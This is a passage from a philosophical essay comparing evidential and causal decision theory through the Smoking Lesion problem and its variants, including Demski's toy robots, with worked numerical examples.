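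This argument assumes that carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to act on the reason, which may be false. As a commenter on the sprinkler essay pointed out, people who badly want to smoke are less likely to follow an argument for giving up. If Susan doesn't know how badly she wants to smoke, finding herself persuaded to give up would be some evidence that she isn't a carrier.

Schwarz describes a case in which everyone can follow EDT and smoking is still evidence of the gene. In Smoking Lesion 2, a gene causes both cancer and an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay healthy. People without it have only a slight desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is.

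To put numbers on it, let smoking be worth 150 to carriers and 10 to everyone else, and keep the usual chances of cancer. If all the carriers smoke and nobody else does, 90 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 10 per cent of abstainers. The EDT values are:

| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| For carriers | 150 − 90 = 60 | −10 |
| For everyone else | 10 − 90 = −80 | −10 |

In this case, everyone follows EDT, and smoking is perfectly correlated with the gene. In the country where everyone followed EDT and nobody smoked, the correlation disappeared because all the citizens had the same utilities and so made the same choice. Here, the gene changes one of the inputs to EDT, so carriers smoke and non-carriers abstain.

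The non-carriers give up 10 and gain nothing, entirely because they don't know their own utilities. If they did, they would know they didn't have the gene. Smoking would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to them and abstaining −10, so EDT would recommend smoking.

Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent but is not fully convinced that it is. It is odd that people can act on a huge difference in desire without ever noticing it. Demski's robots are similarly ignorant of their own preferences. Ahmed might call such cases unrealistic, but Schwarz replies that one coherent case where EDT gives clearly bad advice is enough to cause trouble for the theory. Whether that is right depends on what the theory is for. Evidentialists can ignore Smoking Lesion 2 if they only want good advice for people who know themselves fairly well, but not if they think EDT defines rational choice.

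### When decisions miscarry

The lesion might act after Susan has made up her mind. Bas van Fraassen proposed a problem like this, in which two prisoners who reason alike are each deciding whether to confess. Each thinks that he might fail to carry out his decision, and that if he fails, the other will probably fail in the same way. Armendt (1988) explains in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* that even full knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires doesn't remove this correlation, because the failures don't come from beliefs and desires.

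The lesion-driven trembles described earlier have the same effect on Susan. Suppose 1,000 people share her desire, 900 of them have the lesion, and all of them decide to smoke. If 1 per cent of carriers and 4 per cent of non-carriers fail to smoke, 13 people abstain, 9 with the lesion and 4 without it. The cancer rate is 65.4 per cent among the abstainers and 82.2 per cent among the smokers. EDT therefore assigns −72.2 to smoking and −65.4 to abstaining, and recommends abstaining even though Susan knows exactly what she desires.

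Ahmed replies that in such a case Susan can only choose what to try to do, not whether she smokes. Once she knows her desires, trying to smoke is no sign of the lesion, so EDT tells her to try. Schwarz, who reports this reply, thinks it is correct. It fits how we ordinarily think of decisions, since Susan can't choose whether a slip happens after she decides.

Eells and Sober instead assumed, in Armendt's account, that a rational agent will regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome she cares about. Armendt formulates a similar condition, which he calls symmetric fallibility. For Susan, it would mean that among carriers who share her beliefs and desires, as many people smoke after deciding to abstain as abstain after deciding to smoke, and that the same is true among non-carriers. The two kinds of slip would then cancel out, and the acts would be as uninformative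 as the decisions.

Slips might not cancel out in this way. Eells and Sober answered that if an agent believes her slips are biased, her situation is less suitable for decision theory. EDT's advice would get worse only to the extent that it was inappropriate to ask for it. Armendt doubts that appropriateness comes in degrees. He thinks it makes sense to use decision theory as long as the agent's deliberation can make a difference to what she does.

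The example supports Armendt. Only 13 people in 1,000 fail to carry out their decision, so deliberating is worthwhile. Yet abstainers' cancer rate is almost 17 percentage points lower than smokers', well above the 10-point gap at which EDT recommends abstaining. Ahmed's reply is therefore better for an evidentialist, because it doesn't depend on how the slips are distributed.

### When the lesion affects how people decide

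Ahmed's reply doesn't help if the lesion influences which decision rule people use, because the lesion then affects what they try to do. In Neal's world, everybody wants to smoke, so the desire is no evidence about who has the lesion. Someone who notices that she wants to smoke still puts her chance of having the lesion at 50 per cent, and the cancer rates are still 74 per cent for smokers and 26 per cent for abstainers.

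Ahmed dismissed such a lesion because a realistic one would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice of decision rule would make no difference. But even if we grant this, it shows only that the lesion also promotes smoking in another way. It might both create a craving and affect how people reason.

Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 people with Susan's desire have the lesion, and that 80 per cent of the carriers and 20 per cent of the non-carriers follow CDT and smoke, while everyone else follows EDT and abstains. There are then 740 smokers, of whom 720 have the lesion, and 260 abstainers, of whom 180 have it. The cancer rate is 87.8 per cent among smokers and 65.4 per cent among abstainers. Someone who knows her desire but not her decision rule would therefore still get good news by abstaining.

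Neal finds it odd that Ahmed rejects this kind of influence here, because Ahmed accepts something similar when discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ahmed argues there that the tickle defence can fail because a common cause, such as upbringing, may affect how both prisoners deliberate. If upbringing can do this, it is hard to see why a lesion could not.

Neal calls the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke because they can see that smoking won't harm her, and that evidentialists invented the tickle afterwards to avoid mentioning causes. To support this, he imagines a world where no informative feeling comes before the decision. He still thinks one should smoke there, and he expects most people to agree. They may find it less natural to think of a physical condition changing how they reason than changing what they want, but Neal points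 out that brain injuries and strokes can change how people reason.

Neal then challenges evidentialists who would abstain in his world to explain why they would smoke when the lesion affects desire. They can simply answer that the choice gives new evidence about the lesion in his world, but not when Susan already knows her desire. This is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the reason to smoke in both cases is that smoking is harmless. Neal offers no evidence about what most people would say, so his explanation of the popular verdict is a guess.

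### Where the two theories must agree

Demski has put the general claim behind the tickle defence in terms of causal diagrams: CDT and EDT can differ only if the agent doesn't observe some direct cause of her decision. Let K be a full list of the direct causes of Susan's choice. If she knows K, then:

P(cancer | smoke and K) = P(cancer | do(smoke) and K)

EDT uses the probability on the left and CDT the one on the right. These probabilities are equal because, unless smoking causes cancer, smoking and cancer can be correlated only through something that influences the choice to smoke. Any such influence must pass through one of the direct causes in K. Once Susan holds those causes fixed, her smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

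An unobserved cause of someone's choice doesn't always make the theories disagree. Something leads 12.5 per cent of people who want to smoke to abstain, and Susan may not know what it is. Her ignorance makes no difference if that cause is unrelated to the lesion, as the argument for the tickle defence assumes. The theories disagree only if the cause is also connected to cancer by some route other than her choice.

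EDT needs some harmless influence on the choice to remain unknown. If Susan knew everything that determined her choice, she could work out what she was going to do, and EDT could not assign a value to the other act. The claim also assumes that the causal diagram is complete, so that every correlation has a causal explanation.

Sobel raises a different problem for the claim that self-knowledge brings the theories together. In his Popcorn Problem, you are at the cinema and nearly certain that the popcorn has sold out. But you also believe that whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes a message too briefly for you to notice, and that you will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the message influences you. The outcomes are:

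| | There is popcorn | There is none |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good | very bad |
| Stay | bad | so-so |

According to CDT, you should stay, because there is almost certainly no popcorn, but according to EDT, you should go, because going would be strong evidence that there is some. Sobel grants Eells that monitoring your own deliberation would remove the correlation. As you become confident that you will go, you also become confident that there is popcorn, until you believe this whether or not you go. You should still go according to EDT. Applying CDT to your new credences would now give the same answer, but Sobel thinks you should never have acquired them.

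An evidentialist could answer that you know why you are inclined to go. If the inclination comes from your calculation rather than the hidden message, it is no evidence of popcorn. You should then remain nearly certain that there is none, and EDT recommends staying. But this answer works only if you can distinguish the effects of the calculation from those of a message you can't perceive.

Susan doesn't have this problem because smoking is a dominant act. Once her choice is no longer evidence about the lesion, EDT favours smoking by 10 whatever her credence that she has it. As Sobel notes, Eells's argument establishes agreement in cases with a dominant act, provided deliberation removes the correlation.

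Huttegger accepts that self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree. He says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she considers correct. On his account, EDT and CDT can disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the agent thinks hidden factors also influence her choice. He sees nothing irrational in thinking this, but says that such an agent is partly observing herself and not simply acting on her reasons.

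This describes many real smokers fairly well. People who have tried to quit often suspect that their choices depend on more than their considered reasons, and they still need advice. Ahmed remarks, in a passage that Neal cites, that anyone who can detect the tickle isn't in a genuine smoking lesion case, meaning one that could test which theory is right. The defence therefore protects EDT from the standard example but leaves open what a smoker should do if she can't detect the tickle. Under EDT, a smoker who is 90 per cent sure of her craving should abstain and one who is 98 per cent sure should smoke, although smoking is equally harmless for both.

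## Learning in stages before and during the choice

If Susan can't tell from her own feelings whether she is likely to have the lesion, she might find out from a medical test. She might also get evidence from the cigarettes she has already smoked, or from noticing what she has just decided. EDT's advice can change at each stage, although nothing she learns alters what smoking does to her.

### A free test for the lesion

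Suppose a free and painless scan would show for certain whether Susan has the lesion, and she still takes the survey's figures as her credences. EDT recommends smoking after either result, since smoking is worth −80 and abstaining −90 if she has the lesion, and smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10 if she doesn't. Without the scan, EDT recommends abstaining.

Susan can foresee all this before she decides whether to have the scan. If choosing the scan is no evidence about the lesion, each result has a 50 per cent chance, and the scan is worth 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40. Declining the scan and abstaining is worth −26. According to EDT, she should decline, and should be willing to give up to 14 units of utility to avoid a free test. Under CDT, her expected utility is −40 with or without the scan, since she would smoke anyway, so she has no reason to seek or avoid it.

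A less accurate test might not change EDT's advice. Suppose the test is right 90 per cent of the time, for carriers and non-carriers alike, and its errors have nothing to do with smoking. After a positive result, Susan's credence in the lesion is 97 per cent given that she smokes and 69 per cent given that she abstains. Her chance of cancer is still about 22 percentage points higher if she smokes, so EDT recommends abstaining. EDT recommends smoking whichever result she gets only if the test's accuracy is above about 96 per cent.

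### Why free evidence ought to help

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence is always worth having before a decision. You can ignore the evidence and do what you would have done without it, so it seems that you can't expect to do worse by looking. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) calls this principle Value of Evidence and also cites proofs by Leonard Savage and Frank Ramsey.

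The proof has two steps:

1. The value of an act now is the average of its values after each possible result, weighted by the chance of each result.
2. After each result, the best act is worth at least as much as the act you would have chosen without looking. The average value of choosing after you look is therefore at least as high.

Step 1 fails for Susan under EDT. Abstaining is worth −90 if she has the lesion and −10 if she doesn't, which averages −50 with equal weights. But EDT values abstaining at −26, because it gives the lesion a weight of only 20 per cent if she abstains. The loss of 14 arises because EDT uses that weight to value abstaining but a weight of 50 per cent to value the scan.

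Wells (2020), in *Evidence and Rationalization*, weights the results differently. In Viewcomb, his variant of Newcomb's problem, Ted may look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take one box or both. Whatever he sees, EDT will then recommend taking both. Looking therefore implies taking both boxes, which a predictor that is 60 per cent reliable would probably have foreseen. On this reasoning, the box has only a 40 per cent chance of containing the million dollars if Ted looks, so looking is worth $401,000, compared with $600,000 for taking one box straight away.

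If we apply the same reasoning to Susan, having the scan implies that she will smoke, so her credence in the lesion given the scan is 80 per cent. The scan is then worth −64, and she should give up as much as 38 units to avoid it.

These weights make more sense for Ted than for Susan. Ted's predictor forecasts his choice however he makes it, but the lesion needn't be linked to smoking in every circumstance. Among people who follow EDT, both carriers and non-carriers will smoke after a scan. For Susan, it matters whether carriers are more willing to have the scan. If a fraction c of the people who accept it are carriers, the scan is worth −80c, and EDT recommends declining when c is above 32.5 per cent.

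### Three figures that don't always fit together

The figure of 14 depends on a hidden assumption about how likely Susan thinks she is to smoke. If her credence that she will smoke is s, her overall credence in the lesion must be:

0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

This equals 50 per cent only if s is 50 per cent, as it is in the survey, where half the population smokes. But someone who knows that she follows EDT, and that EDT recommends abstaining, should be nearly sure that she will abstain, so she can't keep all three figures of 80, 20 and 50 per cent.

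If she keeps the two conditional figures, her overall credence in the lesion falls to about 20 per cent. If she keeps the overall figure, her credence given that she abstains rises to about 50 per cent. Now suppose that someone unexpectedly offers her the scan, and that accepting is no evidence about the lesion:

| What she keeps | Credence in the lesion | Abstaining without the scan | Having the scan |
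|---|---|---|---|
| 80% given smoking, 20% given abstaining | 20% | −26 | −16 |
| 50% overall | 50% | −50 | −40 |

Either way, the scan is better by 10. If Susan is sure that she will abstain, abstaining gives her no new evidence, and the scan's only effect is that she goes on to enjoy a cigarette. She would decline the scan only if she were uncertain what she would do or regarded accepting it as bad news. If she keeps the two conditional figures, then under EDT she should decline only when her credence that she will smoke is above about 21 per cent.

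Philosophers disagree about whether Susan can have a credence like s while she is deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Isaac Levi denied that people can have credences about their own acts while deliberating. If Levi is right, EDT can't use the ordinary definition of conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the act. James Joyce replies that people may have such credences, and that someone who regards herself as free needn't base them on earlier evidence about what she will do. Susan could then begin at 50 per cent, but she could hardly stay there once she had worked out what EDT recommends and resolved to follow it.

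Refusing the scan is therefore a problem for EDT only if Susan has the survey's credences. If the tickle defence applies to her, EDT would have her smoke with or without the scan, so accepting it would not leave her worse off.

### When CDT refuses free evidence

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz explains that CDT always respects the value of free evidence if looking is not itself a symptom of anything that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Nielsen's 2024 proof that only CDT respects the value of information. But *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* (Maher 1990) showed that even CDT may advise against a free observation if looking is a symptom.

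In Maher's example, a psychologist called Finkelstein puts a coin in a black box and another in a white box. You may bet that the black box's coin is heads up, winning 50 cents if you are right and losing a dollar if you are wrong. Before deciding, you may look in the white box. Finkelstein has tried to predict whether you will look, and placed the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that you would.

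Suppose Finkelstein is 70 per cent reliable, your initial credence in heads is 50 per cent, and the white box's coin is uninformative. If you look, your credence in heads will rise to 70 per cent, simply because you looked. Betting will then be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 cents, so you will bet. But by your present credences the bet is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 cents. Under CDT, you should therefore not look, since looking would lead you to make a bet that you now consider bad.

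Maher adds that CDT never gives this advice to someone who can control her future choices, since she could look in the white box and still decline to bet. Under EDT, by contrast, Susan's scan wouldn't become useful even if she could bind herself, because she could only commit to ignoring the result.

Wells concludes from Maher's work that refusing free evidence does not by itself favour either theory. He thinks EDT has a worse problem, which is that it sometimes lets people use evidence to choose which advice they will receive. In his Switch Problem, Sue may take one of two boxes, one of which contains $100. A predictor used coin tosses to place the money and set a red and a green switch, with rules that depended on which box she expected Sue to take.

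Sue may look at one switch before choosing. If she finds the red switch on, box A is worth $100 under EDT and box B about $67. If she finds it off, A is worth about $33 and B nothing. Either way, she should take A. If she looks at the green switch, she should take B, whether it is on or off. Before she looks, each box is worth $50 under EDT, and so is looking at either switch, so any of these choices is permitted. Wells objects that people can then control what rationality requires of them by choosing which switch to look at.

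A payment would produce something similar in Susan's case. If having the scan is no evidence about the lesion and someone pays her 15 units to have it, accepting is worth −25, while abstaining from smoking without the scan is worth −26. Under EDT she should accept, knowing that she will then have to smoke, although smoking without the scan would be irrational.

### Learning from earlier cigarettes

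Susan's past choices also give her evidence about whether she has the lesion. Suppose she can smoke several cigarettes, one after another, each worth 10. Given whether she has the lesion, her choices are independent, with the usual 80 per cent chance of smoking each cigarette if she has it and 20 per cent if she doesn't. Cancer still depends only on the lesion, and she considers only the next cigarette.

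Each cigarette multiplies the odds that she has the lesion by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. The odds begin at 1 to 1, so after three cigarettes they are 64 to 1. Her next choice then gives:

| Already smoked | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she abstains | Difference in points | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 26.0% | 48 | −64.0 | −26.0 |
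| 1 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 35 | −75.3 | −50.0 |
| 2 | 88.8% | 74.0% | 15 | −78.8 | −74.0 |
| 3 | 89.7% | 85.3% | 4 | −79.7 | −85.3 |

CDT recommends smoking every cigarette, while EDT advises against the first three but recommends the fourth. By then, Susan is so confident she has the lesion that smoking another cigarette gives her very little new evidence. The same reasoning would lead a novice to abstain and a habitual smoker to keep smoking.

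Refusals have a similar effect. After three of them, the odds of the lesion are 1 to 64. Smoking the next cigarette would raise her chance of cancer by only about 4 points compared with refusing it, so EDT recommends smoking it. That cigarette brings the odds back up to 1 to 16, where the difference between smoking and refusing is 15 points, so EDT recommends refusing again. A beginner who followed EDT at each step would refuse the first three cigarettes and then alternate between smoking one and refusing one.

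This calculation requires Susan to be surprised by behaviour that she could have predicted. Once she has smoked three cigarettes and knows that she follows EDT, she can work out that she will smoke the fourth whether or not she has the lesion, so she learns nothing about the lesion from smoking it. She would also learn nothing from predictable refusals, so refusing three cigarettes on principle couldn't justify smoking a fourth. The table applies more naturally to someone who smoked three cigarettes before hearing of EDT and still doesn't know how she will make her next choice.

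### Between deciding and acting

Susan could also learn something after making up her mind but before lighting the cigarette. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, used this interval in the book's second edition (1983) to bring EDT's advice into line with CDT's. He proposed choosing a ratifiable act, one that still looks best when you suppose that your final decision is to perform it.

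Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. Suppose that you have decided on act A. For every act B, including A itself, calculate:

value of B given A = the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × U(B and K)

The K's are states that your acts can't influence. A is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher value than A in this calculation. For Susan, with the survey's figures, the values are:

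| Decision she supposes she has made | Credence in the lesion | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 80% | −64 | −74 |
| To abstain | 20% | −16 | −26 |

Whether Susan supposes that she has decided to smoke or to abstain, smoking is better by 10, so it is the only ratifiable act. EDT in its usual form compares −64 in the first row with −26 in the second, so the two acts have different chances of the lesion. Jeffrey's test compares acts within a row, where the chance is the same.

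Skyrms's definition uses causal information, because someone has to identify which states Susan's acts can't influence. Joyce similarly objected in 2007 that the motivation for ratifiability appeals to causal relations. On his view, Jeffrey's rule might give the right advice without being a purely evidential theory.

Jeffrey hoped to do without the causal distinction by separating the decision from the act. If Susan decides to abstain and then smokes anyway, her smoking should give her no further evidence about the lesion, because her decision has already given her all the evidence in her choice. This fails if the lesion can still affect whether she smokes after she decides. Suppose 10,000 people have decided to abstain, and 2,000 of them are carriers. If 4 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of non-carriers smoke anyway, 80 people in each group smoke. Half of these smokers have the lesion,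 so their cancer rate is 50 per cent and smoking is worth −40. Those who do abstain have a cancer rate of 25.6 per cent, so abstaining is worth −25.6 and becomes ratifiable on Jeffrey's version of the test.

Smoking may also stop being ratifiable. Of 10,000 people who have decided to smoke, 8,000 are carriers. If 1 per cent of the carriers and 4 per cent of the non-carriers abstain despite their decision, abstaining is worth −50 and smoking −64.4. Abstaining is now the only ratifiable act on Jeffrey's version, while smoking is still the only one on Skyrms's definition. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

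Even without a lesion, a decision and an act can differ in value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, getting through a flooded stretch of road would be the quickest way home, but deciding to try may be a bad idea because the water might be deep enough to swamp the car. Brian Hedden has argued that we should therefore compare decisions with rival decisions. If the lesion influences what people decide, comparing Susan's decisions by their news value again gives roughly −64 and −26.

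Ratifiability has also been used to defend looking at free evidence. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that if CDT is supplemented with a ban on acts that aren't ratifiable, looking is always permitted, even when it is a symptom. The proof works because someone who supposes that she has looked has already taken account of whatever the act of looking indicates.

He also argues that declining to look may be forbidden, but his numerical example is inconsistent. He sets the chance of looking at 50 per cent, and the chance of heads at 60 per cent given looking and 50 per cent otherwise. The overall chance of heads should then be 55 per cent, but he sets it at 50. If we keep the overall 50 per cent and the 60 per cent given looking, the chance of heads given not looking has to be 40 per cent. Declining to look is then worth 0, compared with −0.03 for looking, so declining is ratifiable after all. The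 proof that looking is permitted doesn't depend on this mistake.

### Does deliberation bring the theories together?

Skyrms separates two claims about ratifiability. The first is that if you choose a ratifiable act and it stays ratifiable until you act, it will have the highest causal expected utility once you are certain of your choice. He proves this for any deliberation in which the relevant conditional probabilities change continuously.

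The second claim, that EDT and CDT will agree by the time you act, is more doubtful. Once you are certain of one act, the other acts have no defined value in EDT, so Skyrms considers the values they approach as your certainty grows. He proves that no coherent and continuous way of deliberating makes the theories agree in every case. A way of deliberating is coherent if nobody could exploit your changing credences to sell you bets that lose whatever happens.

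His example is a "nice demon" who predicts your choice perfectly and rewards you for making it. The first act pays 1 and the second pays 2, but only if the demon predicted it. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout. But if you become certain that you will do the first, you are also certain that the demon predicted it, and CDT then values the first act at 1 and the second at 0. Both acts are ratifiable, so ratifiability doesn't settle which is better.

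Susan has only one ratifiable act, so she doesn't face this difficulty, but she may face another if she knows how she makes decisions. Skyrms shows that someone who knows she will maximise causal expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, must already be sure she will choose a ratifiable act. If Susan knows this much about herself, she must be sure from the start that she will smoke. If her credence in the lesion given smoking stays at 80 per cent, her overall credence in the lesion is also 80 per cent before she acts. Because she gives abstaining zero probability, its value is undefined in EDT, so the two theories can't disagree about whether she should abstain.

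### Choosing with a random device

One way to keep both acts possible is to let chance make the final choice. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each act, such as smoking with probability 0.99 and abstaining with probability 0.01. Demski (2017), in *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, proves that EDT and CDT permit the same mixed strategies if four conditions hold:

- The agent chooses an act with more than the minimum probability only if that act has the highest expected utility.
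- Every act has at least a small chance, so that all the conditional probabilities exist.
- The agent knows which mixed strategy she has settled on when she compares the acts.
- Nothing except that strategy directly influences which act she performs.

Suppose Susan has chosen the 99 per cent strategy and now believes she has an 80 per cent chance of having the lesion. The random device doesn't depend on the lesion, so her credence stays at 80 per cent whichever act it selects. Smoking is then worth −64 and abstaining −74 under both theories. If she knows that she has instead chosen to smoke with probability 0.01, her credence in the lesion may be only 20 per cent, but smoking is still better by 10. The 0.01 strategy therefore breaks the first condition, because it gives most of the probability to abstaining, the worse act.

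The proof still holds if the lesion influences which strategy Susan chooses, because she already knows her strategy. But the proof requires that the lesion not interfere with the random device or with her hand afterwards. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls this last condition the hardest to accept, and the slips caused by the lesion violate it.

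The proof also depends on comparing acts rather than strategies. If the lesion influences which strategy people choose, a follower of EDT who compared strategies would favour one with a small chance of smoking, because choosing it would be good news. Demski rules out this comparison because if Susan is certain of her strategy, she has no ordinary conditional probabilities for the others. This makes his definitions consistent, but an evidentialist could reasonably say that Susan needs help choosing a strategy in the first place.

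Demski had hoped that EDT agents could learn all they needed to know about causes by occasionally experimenting with their own acts. He later became less confident in this wider argument because of a puzzle known as XOR blackmail, which seems to involve a causal relation that such experiments wouldn't reveal and that his framework can't represent.

### Committing to a policy beforehand

Suppose Susan must have the scan but can first bind herself to abstain whatever it shows. If binding herself gives the same evidence as an ordinary decision, abstaining is worth −26 before the scan. If she remains free, she will smoke after either result, which is worth −40. Under EDT she should therefore give up as much as 14 units to bind herself. Once she has the result, she will wish she were free to smoke. CDT recommends smoking both before and after the scan, so under CDT she has no reason to give up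 anything to bind herself.

EDT's advice also depends on how Susan commits to a plan, as well as on what the plan is, because a single decision can give different evidence from several separate choices. If she chooses each of four cigarettes separately, and each choice is evidence about the lesion as before, smoking all four is worth 40 − 89.7 = −49.7 and refusing all four is worth −10.3. Smoking just one is best, at −4.7. But if a single decision commits her to smoking all four or none, and gives only as much evidence as one ordinary choice, smoking them is worth 40 − 74 = −34 and refusing them −26. With five cigarettes, smoking them all is worth −24 and refusing them is still worth −26, so EDT would recommend smoking them all.

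CDT can also rank plans differently from the choices that make them up. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, returns to Ahmed's two-stage betting problem, where the predicted choice is between taking one box and taking two. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was right pays $125 if the predictor expected one box and loses $75 otherwise. Taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong pays $175 if the predictor expected one box and loses $25 otherwise, so this plan is $50 better in either case. But after choosing the boxes, the agent will think the prediction was probably right and bet that it was.

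Schwarz defends CDT much as Weirich does, saying that an agent should treat her future choices like another person's unless she can control them now. A plan that looks best as a single choice may therefore be one she can't carry out step by step. CDT doesn't face this conflict in Susan's problem, because smoking is better by 10 at every stage and nothing she decides changes her chance of having the lesion.

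Some writers hope that an agent can avoid such conflicts by choosing a policy at the very beginning and always following it, an approach that Demski calls updateless. He argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that this doesn't change EDT's advice to robots that don't know their own preferences, because they have no useful earlier point at which to choose. Susan has a similar problem. She inherited the lesion, so even a policy she adopted in childhood could be a symptom of it and couldn't prevent it.

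## Amended cases that reverse or unsettle the verdicts

Demski considered the original problem ill-posed, so in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he replaced Susan with robots that follow the same decision theory but want different things. Smoking can then be correlated with death even if every robot follows EDT. Demski meant the case to support CDT, but a commenter changed the payoffs and produced a version that favours EDT. Egan's older Murder Lesion case also counts against CDT.

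### Robots that don't know what they want

A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the cost of getting something to smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the other robots alone.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
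|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all of this, but none knows which type it is. Each robot has one component that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first component has no information about the utility function and can't observe the calculation. A smoke-lover therefore counts smoking as +10 in every decision without knowing that it is a smoke-lover. This rules out the tickle defence, because a robot can learn its type only from what it does.

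Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but defends it as a toy example of an agent that doesn't know something its decisions depend on. He also thinks it is not a particularly bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

Under CDT, a robot's credence that it is a smoke-lover stays at 50 per cent whatever it does. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, as they are for Susan. For the other robots, smoking is worth −51 and abstaining −50, so only the smoke-lovers smoke.

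Under EDT, the values depend on what the robot's act says about its type. Writing L for being a smoke-lover, a smoke-lover assigns these values:

- Smoking: 10 − 100 × P(L | smoke)
- Abstaining: −100 × P(L | abstain)

Smoking is better if the two probabilities differ by less than 10 percentage points, the same threshold as Susan's. Susan took her probabilities from a survey of other people, but the robots' probabilities depend on how robots like them behave.

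### The EDT equilibrium

Suppose every robot has a tiny chance of smoking by accident, regardless of its type. Robots that don't love smoking will smoke only by accident, since smoking lowers their utility by 1 and isn't evidence of anything good.

If smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, half of all smokers and half of all abstainers would be smoke-lovers, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. Smoking would be worth −40 to a smoke-lover, compared with −50 for abstaining, so smoke-lovers would start smoking on purpose. But if they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover and no abstainer would be. Smoking would then be worth about −90 to a smoke-lover and abstaining 0, so they would stop.

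The stable rate is somewhere in between. Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers, and suppose that they smoke k times as often as the accident rate. The share of smokers who are smoke-lovers is then kn/(kn + 1 − n). Since almost every robot abstains, the share of abstainers who are smoke-lovers is very close to n. Smoke-lovers are indifferent between the two acts when these shares differ by 0.1:

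kn/(kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives:

k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (n(0.9 − n)) = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

When half the robots are smoke-lovers, k is 1.5. For example, if there are 20,000 robots and the accident rate is one in a thousand, 10 ordinary robots and 15 smoke-lovers smoke. Smoke-lovers make up 60 per cent of smokers and almost exactly 50 per cent of abstainers, so both acts are worth −50 to them. If they smoked more often, smoking would become worse news and they would cut back, while smoking less often would have the opposite effect. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could produce the right mixture of smoking and abstaining.

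This solution exists only when n is below 0.9. Above that, even if every smoker were a smoke-lover, the two shares would differ by less than 10 points as long as nearly all robots abstained. So a substantial fraction p of the smoke-lovers must smoke. Almost all smokers are then smoke-lovers, and smoke-lovers make up (1 − p)n/(1 − pn) of the abstainers. Setting this share to 0.9 gives:

p = 10 − 9/n

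If 950 of 1,000 robots are smoke-lovers, 500 of the smoke-lovers smoke. The other 450 make up 90 per cent of the 500 abstainers, and both acts are worth −90 to a smoke-lover. A commenter worked out the general solution and checked both formulas with a simulation.

In the country where everybody followed EDT, the correlation between smoking and the lesion disappeared. Among the robots, it weakens only until the gap is 10 points, where EDT is indifferent between smoking and abstaining. This result also differs from Smoking Lesion 2, where all carriers smoked.

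When half the robots are smoke-lovers, almost all the smoke-lovers abstain under EDT and get −100, whereas under CDT they would smoke and get −90. The hunter destroys the same robots either way, so Demski concludes that EDT makes a mistake here and CDT doesn't.

One commenter suggested that the robots could solve their problem by reprogramming themselves to follow CDT with access to their true utility functions. Demski replied that robots that don't love smoking would have reason to refuse. They don't know their own type, so they would worry that the new program might smoke, which they value at −1. They would rather write a dislike of smoking into the program by hand, but choosing to do that would be evidence of their type. The commenter accepted this argument.

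### Payoffs that favour EDT

Another commenter kept the robots' ignorance but changed what they want. No robot now cares whether it is destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure, then makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots hate smoking in any case.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
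| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT and has a credence of 50 per cent that it is a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT can reason that only a smoke-lover would have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it gets ill. Smoking is then worth about 10, so it smokes and does better than the smoke-lover that follows CDT.

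The case is less decisive than it looks, because EDT's advice depends on what other smoke-lovers do. If they all smoke, smoking is strong evidence of being a smoke-lover, and EDT recommends it. If they smoke only by accident, half of all smokers are ordinary robots, so EDT values smoking at −40, as CDT does, and recommends abstaining. EDT favours smoking only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as ordinary robots. Both patterns of behaviour are therefore stable here, whereas neither is stable in Demski's version.

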